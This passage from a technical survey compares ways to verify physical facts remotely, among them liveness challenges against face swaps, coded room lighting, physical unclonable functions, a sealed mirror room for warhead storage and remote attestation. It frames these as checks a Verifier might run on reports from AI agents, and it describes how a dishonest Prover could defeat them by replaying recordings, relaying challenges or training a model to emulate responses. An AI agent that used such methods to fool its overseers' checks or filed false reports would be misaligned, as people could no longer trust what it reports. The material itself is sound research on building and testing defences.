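Response time also provided some evidence. Genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to satisfy the system, compared with 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower when they used a face swap, but the average response time in a session separated attacks from genuine users with an AUC of only 0.732. Requests to cover the face gave the best timing evidence, with an AUC of 0.800, although the picture itself was less revealing. The extra time includes the virtual camera's delay, so it would differ with other equipment.

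Firc and colleagues tested a very small sample of six volunteers from one broad ethnic group, using one server, two tools and rooms with diffuse daylight. They call the study a proof of concept and advise against treating its figures as universal.

### When most of the people checked are genuine

The complete Brno system accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Because two thirds of the sessions were attacks, 70 of the 74 rejections were correct. A company that checks ordinary customers would see a much smaller share of attacks, so its rejections would be wrong far more often.

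Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 1% of them are attackers. The system rejects about 97 of the 100 attackers. It also rejects about 1,100 of the 9,900 genuine users. The share of attackers among all rejected sessions is therefore

97 / (97 + 1,100) ≈ 8%.

More than nine out of ten rejected users have done nothing wrong. Acceptances are much more reliable, because only about 3 of the roughly 8,800 accepted sessions are attacks. If a quarter of all sessions were attacks, about three in four rejections would be correct. Likewise, a Verifier who checks agents' reports needs to estimate how often the reports are false before treating a failed check as proof of deception.

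The 8% is uncertain because four rejections in 36 genuine sessions fit a true rejection rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%, even if we treat the sessions as independent, which they weren't because the same six people repeated them. Across that range, attackers would make up between about 4% and 25% of those rejected. The study also excluded sessions that exceeded a time limit and didn't record how many there were. If genuine users caused some of these, the system would reject more genuine users in practice than the 11.1% suggests.

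### Random colors on a face

*Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses reflected light to avoid the variation in people's reaction times. A screen in front of the person shows a random background color, sometimes with a band of another color across it, while a camera films the face. The face reflects the light without the person having to do anything.

In a simplified model, the brightness I that the camera records in each color channel is the arriving light E multiplied by the reflectance R of the skin:

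I = E × R.

If the same point x on the face is lit by two colors in turn, its reflectance cancels out:

I₁(x)/I₂(x) = E₁(x)/E₂(x).

This ratio reveals which light reached the face, whatever the person's skin color. If two points x and y receive the same light, the light cancels out instead:

I(x)/I(y) = R(x)/R(y).

In practice, this second ratio also reflects the shape of the surface. Face Flashing uses the first ratio to test timing and the second to test whether the object is shaped like a face.

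The timing test works because a screen draws its picture line by line and a camera records each frame in strips. Software can therefore calculate which strips the camera was recording while the screen drew the colored band. It estimates the band's position on the screen from the colors in those strips and compares the estimate with the true position. It repeats this for many frames and multiplies the average error by the spread of the errors. The session fails if the product is too large.

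A forger would have to film the band, calculate how the victim's face should reflect it, and show the result on another screen. By then the camera would have recorded some of the strips. Tang and colleagues estimate that the test tolerates a delay of less than 1/480 of a second, or about 2 milliseconds, when the screen refreshes 60 times a second. They also calculate that a forger who prepares in advance has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing ten colors chosen at random from a set of eight. As with the eight camera directions earlier, that figure doesn't apply to a forger who can see the colors and respond in time.

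Tang and colleagues collected 2,274 videos from 174 participants in six settings, including a subway train and a dark slope outdoors. Accuracy was 98.8% overall and lowest in the dark, at 97.3%. The 98.8% covers only the shape test, because the team switched off the timing test for that measurement. In a test on 3,000 genuine frames and 3,000 frames of videos replayed on ordinary screens, a neural network accepted none of the replayed frames and rejected 75 (2.5%) of the genuine ones.

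There is less evidence for the timing test. In one experiment, a laptop filmed a flashing phone and displayed the colors back to it, and the delay was clearly longer than with a mirror. The researchers also simulated late responses, but they did not test an attacker with specialized fast equipment. They acknowledge that very fast cameras and screens could defeat the method and that a silicone mask might pass.

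Like PyCRA, the method needs hardware that the attacker does not control. An attacker who compromises the camera or the device that produces the colors could learn the random sequence in advance and prepare the right responses. Tang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the hardware is uncompromised in a cash machine or a door lock, but not in a smartphone without additional hardware protection. An agent's own camera would have the same problem if the Prover controlled it.

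### A secret flicker in the room lamps

In *Noise-Coded Illumination For Forensic And Photometric Video Analysis*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) put the random signal into a room's lamps, so that any camera in the room records it. They designed it for speeches and interviews, where the organizers control the lighting but strangers may film the event and publish altered versions.

Each lamp varies in brightness according to a secret code that resembles ordinary camera noise. For one pixel in a still scene, the recorded brightness at time t is

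y(t) = (l + c(t))r + n(t).

Here l is the lamp's normal brightness, c(t) is the coded variation, n(t) is noise, and r is how much of the lamp's light reaches the camera from that point. The value of r depends on the color and angle of the surface and on whether something casts a shadow there.

An analyst who knows the code can estimate r by multiplying the brightness of each frame by the code's value at that moment, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared code values:

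r ≈ Σ c(t)y(t) / Σ c(t)².

The code averages to zero and is unrelated to the noise, so the steady light and the noise largely cancel out. Suppose the flicker typically changes a pixel by half a brightness level, while noise changes it by two. The flicker is invisible in any one frame, but over 450 frames the estimate of r is about five times its typical error (0.25 × √450 ≈ 5.3). Most of the experiments used this length, which is 15 seconds of video at 30 frames a second.

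Repeating this for every pixel produces a "code image", which shows the room as if that lamp were the only light. If several lamps have different codes, the same video yields a separate code image for each. Before computing a code image, the analyst has to find the section of the code that matches the video, which also dates the recording if the lamps never repeat a section.

Altered videos show several kinds of evidence:

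- An object that an editor adds to the video usually appears black in the code image, because it never reflected the lamp's light. It also casts no shadow there. In one example, a stuffed animal added to a conference table was missing both the coded light and the shadow.
- If someone cuts out part of a speech, the code jumps at the cut, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing.
- In a staged interview, an editor replaced answers with material from an earlier sound check. The code revealed that the person had given the answers before the interviewer asked the questions.
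- A change of speed stretches or compresses the code. The method identified a video slowed to 60% of its original speed.

Michael and colleagues tested the lamps in nine real scenes. At one public event, the audience of more than 100 people did not notice the flicker. The paper mainly presents images for an analyst to interpret and measurements of how clearly the code can be recovered, rather than false acceptance and false rejection rates. This makes its results hard to compare with those from Brno.

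The method works best when coded lamps provide most of the light. In an outdoor scene, noise from sunlight prevented the usual match between the video and the code, although the team recovered the code from shaded areas. Constant movement blurs the code images, and very dark or overexposed areas contain little usable signal. Common levels of video compression cause few problems, but extreme compression damages the code images before it hides cuts, because cuts can be detected using the whole picture.

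A forger who knows about the lamps but not the code has to estimate the code from the video. Even small errors tend to leave traces of the original scene or make the new object flicker differently from its surroundings. If the code leaks, the forger still has to make the new object reflect each coded lamp correctly and cast the right shadows in each code image. Michael and colleagues argue that this must be harder than forging a single ordinary picture. They examined several such attacks but don't claim to have covered them all. Changes to the color or brightness of an existing surface, but not its shape, are especially hard to detect.

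In the pump room, a recording from last week would contain last week's flicker. A Verifier who controlled the lamps could therefore reject the recording even if the agent owned the camera. If the site operator controlled the lamps, the operator would know the code too. Michael and colleagues list how to manage access to the codes as an open question.

### Reflexes of the eye

Some involuntary reactions are slower than reflected light but probably more regular than deliberate movements. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes a test that uses two of them at once. A target follows a random path across a screen while its brightness changes at random. An infrared camera records where the person looks and how wide the pupil is.

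Earlier experiments on people found that the eyes begin to follow a moving target after about 80 to 150 milliseconds, and that the pupil reacts to light after 230 to 357 milliseconds. Kably uses 150 and 290 as the expected delays. The score adds the correlation between the gaze and the target's path to the correlation between the pupil and its predicted reaction. It then subtracts 2Φ, where Φ is a penalty for unusual delays:

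Φ = (τ₁ − 150)²/(2σ₁²) + (τ₂ − 290)²/(2σ₂²).

The measured delays of the gaze and the pupil are τ₁ and τ₂, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical variation in genuine users.

Only the ranges for the expected delays come from measurements on people. Kably assumed the amount of variation and simulated both the genuine users and the attacks, with 10,000 trials for each condition. In the simulation, the test separated genuine responses from replayed video with an AUC of 0.996. The results for live forgeries depended on how much time the forger's software needed to draw the eye:

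| Extra delay of the forgery | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| 10 ms | 0.541 | 0.594 | 0.643 |
| 25 ms | 0.717 | 0.902 | 0.966 |
| 50 ms | 0.947 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 75 ms | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The penalty explains the pattern. With the assumed variation of 20 milliseconds for the gaze and 30 for the pupil, Φ averages 1 for a genuine user. An extra delay of 25 milliseconds adds about 1.1 to this average, which ordinary variation can easily hide, while 50 milliseconds adds about 4.5. More rounds reduce the effect of the variation, but they don't help if the forgery has no extra delay. Kably also assumed that the delay varies independently from round to round. If an attacker's equipment is consistently fast, adding rounds will help less than the table suggests.

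The face swaps in Brno were typically at least half a second slower than genuine users, a far larger gap than in this table, but timing still gave an AUC of only 0.732 because people's deliberate movements varied too much. Kably's much better figures rest on the assumptions that reflexes vary by only tens of milliseconds and that a camera can measure them precisely. A study with real people and real forgery software would have to test both.

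Even a perfect timing test would not stop an attacker from relaying the moving target to someone elsewhere and returning that person's natural eye response. Kably suggests also checking the iris's identity continuously, but doesn't include this in the simulation.

### Matching a video to the phone's movement

A phone that records video usually moves with the hand holding it, and its accelerometer measures this movement. *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism* (Rahman, Azimpourkivi and colleagues, 2017) checks videos that witnesses send to news organizations by comparing the movement in the image with the accelerometer readings. Some people film old footage from a screen and present it as their own, so the reported location can be false even if the phone is genuine and the file unedited. But the movement in the old footage probably won't match the movement of the phone filming the screen.

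An earlier system called Movee used an explicit challenge. For the first six seconds, the user had to move the phone towards a target that appeared at random on one side of the display. The test did not cover the footage that followed. Rahman and colleagues explain that an attacker could make the required movement in front of a projected video and then film the rest of the projection undisturbed.

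Their own system, Vamos, checks the whole video without giving the user instructions. It divides the video and the accelerometer readings into short pieces, compares the movement in each, and combines the results. The team collected 160 videos with their accelerometer readings and tested several ways of forging matching readings, by hand and with software. Vamos classified whole videos with more than 93% accuracy against these attacks.

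It also performed surprisingly well when the camera hardly moved, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to small, involuntary hand tremors that are hard to imitate. Readings copied exactly from the movement in the video failed every time, because readings from real sensors never match perfectly.

The attacker in these tests has somebody else's video but not the accelerometer readings that belong to it. A Prover who recorded both last week could submit them today, and they would still match. Vamos can indicate that the video and the readings belong together, but without a new challenge it can't establish when the phone recorded them.

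### Live video of a misleading scene

A forgery can also be a physical object in front of a genuine camera. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) considers a robot with a real person's face and a copy of that person's voice. The robot could respond to requests, and its shadows and reflections would be real, so the video would need no editing.

Chen and Xu did not build such a robot, and the faces of today's robots rarely look human. They tested six forgery detectors on public video of a robot that moves its lips in time with speech. At a setting that flagged 5% of real faces, three detectors flagged 97% to 100% of the robot's frames, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. The results suggest that the successful detectors reacted to the robot's unnatural appearance, so they would lose this advantage as robot faces improve.

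A photograph of a closed valve, hung in front of the real one, is a simpler version of the same problem. The print would reflect the lamps' coded light, so the camera could record the correct flicker even if the real valve were open.

The detectors used with requested actions may not help much here, because researchers built and tested them for faces. Wang and colleagues tried existing detectors on altered surveillance pictures, and those detectors did poorly. None of the studies of requested actions measured whether a request would make a forged picture of machinery easier to detect.

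If an agent relays video from the pump room and the flicker in it matches the current code, the Verifier has good evidence that the feed is live and comes from a room with those lamps. The agent may still describe the scene wrongly. A competent person who knows the room could correct the description by watching the video, but couldn't see a broken gate inside the pipe.

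## Sealed rooms and objects that respond to random settings

Coded lamps, random pauses and watermarked commands all depend on equipment at the site that the Prover cannot read or alter. If the Prover owns the site, there may be no such equipment. The conventional solution is for the Verifier to supply a tamper-resistant sensor containing a secret key that authenticates every measurement. But malware and physical attacks can extract keys from hardware, and the Prover can keep trying as long as the sensor stays at the site.

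Rührmair (2014), in *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, asked whether someone could prove a physical fact over an ordinary digital connection without a secret key or a trusted sensor at the site. In his proposal, the Verifier makes an object, measures it in private and hands it to the Prover. The Prover may open, inspect and alter this "witness object", but should still be unable to convince the Verifier of a false claim. Other researchers developed similar methods for nuclear arms control, where the site's owner is a state with enormous resources.

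### Objects with too much detail to copy

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is an object whose responses to many challenges depend on uncontrollable fine structure that is hard to copy. Pappu and colleagues described an optical version in 2002, a small transparent block full of tiny spheres. A laser beam entering the block scatters many times and leaves as a speckled pattern of light. The challenge is the point and angle at which the beam enters, and the response is the pattern, which changes if either the point or the angle changes.

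Before giving the block away, the Verifier records the responses to a random selection of challenges and keeps the list secret. Later, the Verifier sends the Prover a challenge from the list, compares the answer with the recorded one, and deletes the entry so that nobody can reuse it. The block must have so many possible challenges that the Prover can't record all the responses in advance. Calculating a new response from known ones must also be impractical.

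Rührmair points out that a correct answer proves only that the Prover has access to the object. The answer proves the object is at the site only if the site has no physical exchange with the outside world apart from the digital connection. Otherwise, the Prover could relay the challenge to a block elsewhere. In *Remote quantum-safe authentication of entities with physical unclonable functions*, Nikolopoulos (2021) found that earlier protocols for authenticating people or devices with PUFs either worked only over short distances or were vulnerable to emulation, in which an attacker imitates the object's responses.

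### Proving a temperature

For a proof of temperature, the witness object is a chip whose responses depend on small manufacturing differences in its circuits. Designers normally try to keep such responses constant when the chip warms up. Rührmair instead wants the response R to depend on both the challenge C and the temperature t:

R = F(C, t).

The Verifier brings the chip to each of k temperatures and, at each one, records a list of random challenges and the chip's responses. When the Prover later claims that the chip is at temperature T, the Verifier sends n challenges from the list for T and accepts the claim if the answers match the recorded responses. Enough entries for w proofs at any of the k temperatures means w × n × k in total. For example, 100 proofs with 50 challenges each and 20 temperatures need 100,000 entries.

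A match indicates that the chip was at temperature T when it produced the answers, but the rest of the room may be colder or warmer, as with the thermometer in front of the hairdryer. A Prover who keeps the chip in a small oven would pass the test without forging anything.

Rührmair suggested a circuit called a bistable ring. Between 5.8% and 9.9% of its challenge-response pairs change with temperature but are otherwise fairly stable. *Intrinsic Functions for Securing CMOS Computation* (Xu, 2016) describes machine-learning attacks that predict this circuit's responses. Combining the outputs of several rings made prediction harder, and for some combinations the attack did no better than chance.

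Chatterjee, Sahoo and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Proofs for Sensor Data using FPGA based Physically Unclonable Functions*, noted a different weakness. A chip may respond the same way at two temperatures, so the Verifier could accept the wrong one. In their revised protocol, the Prover's device adds a code for the measured temperature to the challenge, which makes the responses differ. The researchers tested the circuit on eight programmable chips at temperatures from −20 to 80 °C.

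A model trained on 200,000 challenge-response pairs predicted each of the four bits in a response with 76% to 79% accuracy, so it would get all four right up to about 39% of the time, compared with about 6% for blind guessing. Chatterjee and colleagues consider the model's accuracy low, but their protocol sends just one challenge per reading.

The revised protocol also assumes an outside attacker who doesn't have the chip and can't change its surroundings, but a Prover who owns the site has the chip and can choose which temperature code to add. The chip's responses were 79% to 88% consistent across the temperature range, so a response may depend more on the temperature the Prover reports than on the real one.

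Ordinary memory chips may also work. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at zero or one, and some cells settle differently at different temperatures. Usmani (2018), in *Applications Of Physical Unclonable Functions on ASICS and FPGAs*, measured ten chips between 0 and 55 °C to produce a separate key for each temperature. This could help two devices that trust each other, but a dishonest owner could record the chip's starting pattern at every temperature and replay it later.

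### Proving distance and destruction

In Rührmair's proof of distance, the laser passes through two optical blocks, one behind the other, and produces a pattern that depends on the gap between them. The Verifier records patterns for a range of gaps before handing over the blocks, then checks a claimed distance the same way as a claimed temperature. The method could detect changes down to about the wavelength of the light, less than a thousandth of a millimeter. It can't prove distances of a meter or more, and it works only with the two special blocks, so one of the Prover's own objects would need a block attached to it.

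A Prover can prove the destruction of an object made of one optical block enclosed in another. The Verifier first records the inner block's responses alone, then encloses it in the outer block and records the responses of the two together. The Prover answers challenges for the complete object, melts or dissolves the outer layer, and then answers challenges for the inner block. Correct answers to both sets show that the Prover removed the outer layer in between. This works only if nobody can rebuild the outer layer, copy the complete object, or work out the inner block's responses while the outer layer is still there.

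Rührmair also describes a quantum version of this proof. The Verifier sends the Prover a series of photons, each polarized in one of two ways that correspond to different measurement settings. The Prover must store the photons until the Verifier later announces a random setting for each one. The Prover then measures each photon with its announced setting and reports the result. The Verifier checks only the photons whose announced setting matches the one used to prepare them.

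A measurement at the wrong setting destroys the original information, so a Prover who measured the photons early would make mistakes. A Prover who picked the settings at random would have a three in four chance of getting each checked result right, and less than a one in a million chance of passing 50 checks. The proof requires a quantum memory that can hold the photons until the Verifier asks for them.

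*Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) tested the circuit-based and optical proofs in proof-of-concept experiments. These methods don't extend easily to photographs. A camera with p pixels and s brightness levels can record sᵖ different images, far too many for the Verifier to list. Rührmair suggests testing each pixel separately instead, but leaves the details to future work. For a camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, one challenge per pixel and level would still take 256 million entries.

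### A storage room with rotating mirrors

Non-deployed nuclear warheads make up about 70% of the global stockpile and fall outside existing arms-control agreements. Their owners keep them in bunkers that satellites can't see into, and may refuse cameras or regular inspections. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe et al., 2023) presents a way to monitor such a store by turning the whole room into a physical unclonable function (PUF).

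The test room was a steel container 6 meters long, 2.2 meters wide and 2.1 meters high, which held empty 55-gallon drums. It also held two antennas with no direct line of sight between them, surrounded by 20 small aluminum mirrors, each on its own motor. Radio waves from one antenna bounced off the mirrors, walls and drums before reaching the other, so the signal that arrived depended on the position of everything in the container.

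A challenge is a list of 20 mirror angles. For the response, the equipment measures how strongly the signal gets through at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz, where the wavelengths are about 10 to 3.3 centimeters. Setting the mirrors and taking the measurement takes about 0.4 seconds. Two responses **a** and **b** differ by the distance

d(**a**, **b**) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

summed over the 100 frequencies. Noise, temperature and humidity cause small differences even when the mirror angles are the same. Over four weeks, these differences remained clearly smaller than the differences between randomly chosen challenges.

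The Verifier visits once to install the equipment, record a secret list of random challenges and their responses, and have the room sealed. The Verifier then sends challenges remotely, and the Prover has to return each response within a short agreed time. The Verifier deletes each entry after a successful check. One check a minute for a year would use 525,600 entries, which would take about 58 hours to record at 0.4 seconds each.

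Each mirror turns in steps of 1.8 degrees, which gives it 200 positions, so twenty mirrors have 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, settings. Many of these produce nearly the same response, because a single mirror has to turn about 44 degrees before the change is reliably detectable weeks later. Tobisch and colleagues therefore count only eight useful positions per mirror, or 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) settings. Measuring all of them would take roughly 15 billion years.

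To test the room's sensitivity, they put one drum on a movable table and measured the responses to 100 challenges at each position. Moving the drum about 1 millimeter changed the average response by more than the alarm threshold, which they set three standard deviations above the normal difference between repeated measurements. Moving it 7.5 millimeters changed the response as much as removing a drum would.

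Such a sensitive test can also cause false alarms. If the normal differences followed a bell curve, an undisturbed room would exceed the threshold about 0.13% of the time. With one check a minute, that would mean about two false alarms a day.

### Opening, copying or simulating the room

A Prover might try to open the room between two challenges, remove something and put everything back. To prevent this, Tobisch and colleagues suggest leaving perhaps only a minute between challenges. They also suggest mixing in decoys, which are random challenges that aren't on the secret list. The Verifier can't check the answers to decoys, but they make the list last longer. Because the Prover can't tell which challenges are decoys, it doesn't know when it could safely open the room.

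The protection depends on the proportion of challenges that are real. Suppose the Verifier sends one challenge a minute and one in ten is a real challenge from the list. A disturbance lasting five challenges would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of escaping a real check, while one lasting an hour would have a 0.2% chance. After a permanent removal, the Prover would almost certainly fail a check soon, unless it had another source of correct answers.

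One such source would be a second room with identical radio reflections. If a drum a millimeter out of place is noticeable, the copy would have to be extremely accurate. Tobisch and colleagues suggest making the room harder to copy by adding objects with complicated random shapes, such as balls of crumpled aluminum foil, just before sealing it. They argue that copying the room would be difficult, but don't report trying it.

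Another source would be a computer simulation. A full electromagnetic simulation of the container would involve about a trillion unknowns, and the Prover would have only a few seconds to finish it. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that this is a thousand times more unknowns than in the largest simulations run on supercomputers at the time. Ray tracing, which follows individual wave paths, is faster, but Tobisch and colleagues consider it unsuitable for such a reflective container.

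These arguments apply to a detailed physics simulation. An attacker doesn't need that much accuracy, because any answer within the alarm threshold will pass. A model trained on past responses might produce such answers with much less computation.

### Learning the room's responses

Tobisch and colleagues tested this attack themselves. They measured more than 5 million challenge-response pairs, with between 4 and 20 of the mirrors moving, and trained several kinds of models to predict the response from the mirror angles. The largest training sets contained 1.28 million pairs and took up to seven days to collect. The most accurate model was a neural network with eight hidden layers of 3,072 neurons each.

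The system counted as broken if the network's average error fell below the alarm threshold. This criterion favors the attacker, because a network that only just meets it would still give many answers that fail. The network did not meet this criterion with 16 to 20 moving mirrors and about a million training pairs.

But its error kept falling as the training set grew, and it followed a power law,

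E ≈ cN^(−α),

where N is the number of training pairs and c and α are constants fitted to the results. Extending this line, the team estimated that the network would break a system with 16 mirrors after about 3 million pairs, or two weeks of continuous measurement. For 20 mirrors, it would need about 11 million pairs, or eight weeks. That is almost nine times as much data as the largest training set, so the eight weeks are an extrapolation. The experiment itself shows only that this network failed with about a million pairs.

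The estimate could be too high or too low. Tobisch and colleagues cite research on other deep-learning problems suggesting that better network designs reduce c but leave α unchanged. Even a modest reduction in c can save an attacker a lot of time. Halving c divides the data needed by 2^(1/α). If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 11 million pairs would drop to 2.75 million, which take about 13 days to measure.

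Eight weeks is also short compared with the life of an arms-control agreement. The Prover has the mirrors and antennas on site and can measure new pairs between the Verifier's challenges. Once the network is trained, the Prover could empty the room and use the network to answer. The network could probably produce answers faster than the real mirrors can turn, so a deadline wouldn't expose it.

Tobisch and colleagues' main defense is to add mirrors. Their data suggest that the number of pairs an attacker needs grows as roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors, based on the two estimates of 3 million and 11 million. At that rate, a room with 40 mirrors would resist the attack for about eight years, but this figure extends an extrapolation well beyond any system the team tested. The attacker can't run the measurements in parallel because there is only one room.

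### A detector that records neutrons in its own structure

A warhead inspection may also require measurements inside the host country's facility. The inspectors then fear that the host will alter the readings, and the host fears that the inspectors have hidden a spying device in the measuring instrument. To address both concerns, Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, built a detector without electronics.

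The detector is a small glass vial of gel that contains liquid droplets a tenth of a millimeter wide and millions of much smaller solid spheres. A neutron with enough energy can turn a droplet into a bubble about six times as wide, which pushes the nearby spheres aside. This changes the pattern a laser makes when it shines through the vial. The inspectors record a secret list of patterns before bringing the vials to the site, and compare it with the new patterns after the measurement.

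To check that a container holds no weapons material, the two sides place it between a neutron source and a group of vials. The source's neutrons have too little energy to create bubbles, but uranium-235 or plutonium-239 in the container would release some that have enough. Afterwards, both sides shuffle the vials, so that the host can't expose dummies and save the real vials for the laser test. The host can use its own laser and camera to read the vials' patterns. If the patterns haven't changed, no neutrons created bubbles in the vials. The host can also cut open some of the vials to look for hidden devices.

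In the experiments, a neutron generator stood in for the nuclear material. Philippe and d'Errico converted each pattern into a string of bits and counted the share of bits that changed, which is 50% for two unrelated patterns. In the vials with the most spheres, the share reached 50% after one to nine bubbles. A single neutron had about a 1 in 4,400 chance of producing a bubble as it crossed a vial, so an inspection needs enough neutrons to make a missed detection unlikely.

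Each vial has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ distinguishable challenges. Philippe and d'Errico estimate that calculating one response would take a supercomputer about three years per cubic centimeter of gel, even if the attacker knew the position of every particle. As of 2020, they knew of no successful machine-learning attack on optical PUFs. The host would also have much less time to collect training data than the owner of a sealed room, because the inspectors keep the vials until the inspection, which lasts days or perhaps weeks.

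The same material in the vial detects the neutrons and identifies the detector, so forging a reading would require changing or copying that material. A separate signing chip, by contrast, would sign false readings as well as true ones. The physical arrangement still matters, because a vial in the wrong place would accurately record that no neutrons reached it.

### Comparing warheads without revealing their design

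A host may also have to prove that an object is a warhead of a certain type without revealing how it is built. Inspectors have traditionally planned to use an "information barrier", a device that measures secret data but displays only a pass or fail. Again, neither side can easily trust a device the other side supplied. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe a procedure that never records the secret data in readable form. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because the Verifier learns only whether the claim is true.

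Suppose the host claims that two warheads, A and B, are identical. The host exposes two films with a negative of A's radiograph and seals them in envelopes. The inspector then randomly decides which warhead goes with which film. Each warhead adds its positive image to the negative on its film. If the positive and negative match, the film comes out uniformly gray and shows nothing about the design. If they don't, part of an image remains.

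A host who wants to pass off a fake as B could prepare one negative that matches A and another that matches the fake. The inspector would pair them correctly half the time, so a single test catches the host with a probability of 50%. After n repetitions, the probability is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

or 99.9% for ten tests. Testing many warheads at once takes fewer repetitions. If the host has to show that 25 objects match a reference and one of them is fake, the fake's special negative has only a 1 in 26 chance of ending up with the fake. The test therefore exposes the host about 96% of the time, and the leftover image may also reveal secret design information.

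Seeing the inspector's choice doesn't help the host, who had to seal the films beforehand. In the mirror room, by contrast, the Prover sees each challenge before answering and can give it to a trained model. But the film procedure requires an inspector on site and shows only that the objects match one another, so all 26 can pass if the reference object is also a fake. Philippe and colleagues ran a first experiment with a grid of non-electronic neutron detectors instead of film.

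### What the first visit has to establish

The mirror room also depends on its starting state. If a drum was already empty when the Verifier recorded the list, later responses will still match the list. The Verifier therefore has to inspect the contents by some other means before the room is sealed. The list must also stay secret, even though the Verifier records it on the Prover's property. Rührmair discusses, only in theory, "public" virtual proofs that would need no secret list and would let the Prover make the witness object.

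Nothing in the room may change after the visit. This suits stored warheads, artworks or currency, but few places where an AI agent would work. In a pumping station, people walk around, motors vibrate and valves move. A robot would change the room's responses by doing its job, and the Verifier would have to return and record a new list after every authorized change.

The method might also work for a valve that has to stay closed in a locked chamber all winter, although nobody has reported such a test. An AI agent could operate the mirrors and pass on the measurements, since the Verifier doesn't have to trust the equipment or the connection. Turning the valve's handle would probably change the responses, but a gate breaking off inside the pipe would not, because the radio waves don't pass through steel.

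A correct response also doesn't prove where the room is. A steel container blocks most outside radio signals, so it would probably give the same responses in another city if the move didn't shift the drums or mirrors at all.

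## Remote attestation, and timing an answer to locate the device

The mirror room is meant to let the Verifier check a site without trusting any key or device there. Remote attestation, by contrast, relies on trusting a device that holds a secret key its owner supposedly cannot extract. The device uses this key to sign evidence about its hardware and the software it is running. Cloud customers use such evidence to check that a rented server runs the program they sent. At the pumping station, it could show that the controller reporting on the valve runs the approved software, but not whether the valve is shut or where the controller is. Engineers have tried to locate devices by timing their answers.

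### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual vocabulary. The "attester", here the valve controller, produces the evidence. A "verifier" judges the evidence and a "relying party" acts on the verdict, though one organization may do both. An "endorser", typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence. A "reference value provider" supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

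One exchange could go like this:

1. When the controller starts, code in read-only memory calculates a hash of the next program before running it. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if anything in the program changes. That program measures the next one in the same way, up to the operating system and perhaps the application that reads the valve switch.
2. The Verifier sends a nonce.
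3. A protected part of the controller signs the nonce together with the hashes.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's endorsement and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The Verifier compares the hashes with the reference values and gives the relying party its verdict.

An altered program could report a false hash of itself, so an earlier program has to measure it before it runs. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the Verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's claims about that code.

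Attestation proves which code a machine loaded but doesn't prove that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology that AMD's server processors use to isolate rented virtual machines. An AI agent whose software matched every reference value could still misread a photograph, as the agents in RUIBench did.

### Showing that the evidence is recent

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to the nonce. If the device has a trustworthy clock, it can sign the time along with the evidence. But many protected environments have no clock of their own, and whoever controls the rest of the machine can change the clock outside the environment.

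The other alternative is an "epoch ID", a value that a central service sends to all devices and Verifiers at intervals. Each device includes the latest one in its evidence. This suits large fleets, because a Verifier doesn't have to create and store a separate nonce for every device. But the evidence can be somewhat older, up to 20 minutes if the service sends a new ID every ten minutes and the Verifier accepts the two latest.

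A verdict can also become outdated. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the "passport model", the device receives the verdict and shows it to relying parties, perhaps long afterwards. In the "background-check model", the relying party forwards the device's evidence to the Verifier. If nonces are used, someone must also decide who creates them. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft on devices that request digital certificates, allows either the certificate authority or a separate Verifier to do so.

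All these methods show when the device signed its answer, not when it took the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older than the signature, and make the signer responsible for keeping the values current. The valve controller could sign a nonce at ten o'clock together with a switch reading it saved at nine. Similarly, a hash taken at startup can't reveal that an intruder changed the program in memory an hour later.

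### Timing a checksum instead of trusting a chip

Many cheap sensors have no protected key. Software-only attestation tries to do without one by measuring how long a calculation takes. In *SWATT* (2004), Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues used the Verifier's nonce to generate an unpredictable sequence of memory addresses. The device reads its memory in that order and combines the contents into a checksum. The Verifier calculates the expected checksum from its own copy of the correct memory contents and measures how long the device takes to answer.

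An attacker who has altered the memory can keep a copy of the original contents and use them for the checksum. But the attacker's program has to test every address and redirect some of the reads, which makes each step slower. Suppose a controller has 16,384 bytes of memory, runs at 4 million cycles a second and needs 23 cycles per read. Reaching nearly every byte of an n-byte memory in random order takes roughly n ln n reads. For this controller, that is 159,000 reads, which take about 0.9 seconds. If the attacker's test adds three cycles to each read, the answer arrives 0.12 seconds late, a slowdown of 13%.

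A year later, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary computers in *Pioneer*. Its checksum covers only a small checking function. Once the Verifier confirms that this function is intact, the function hashes the program of interest and starts it.

Both methods need a checksum program that nobody can make faster, and a Verifier who knows exactly which processor the device has. The device must also be unable to get help, because a faster computer elsewhere could calculate the right answer in time. A Verifier connecting over the internet can hardly rule this out. Network delay also varies, which can hide a small slowdown in the checksum.

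Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) raised a different objection in *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices*. They demonstrated attacks in which malicious code on small sensors survived the check, for example by staying in memory that the checksum didn't cover. Perrig and van Doorn published a rebuttal. The dispute shows how much the check depends on hardware details, which a designer has to get right for each model of device.

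### Attacks on processors with protected keys

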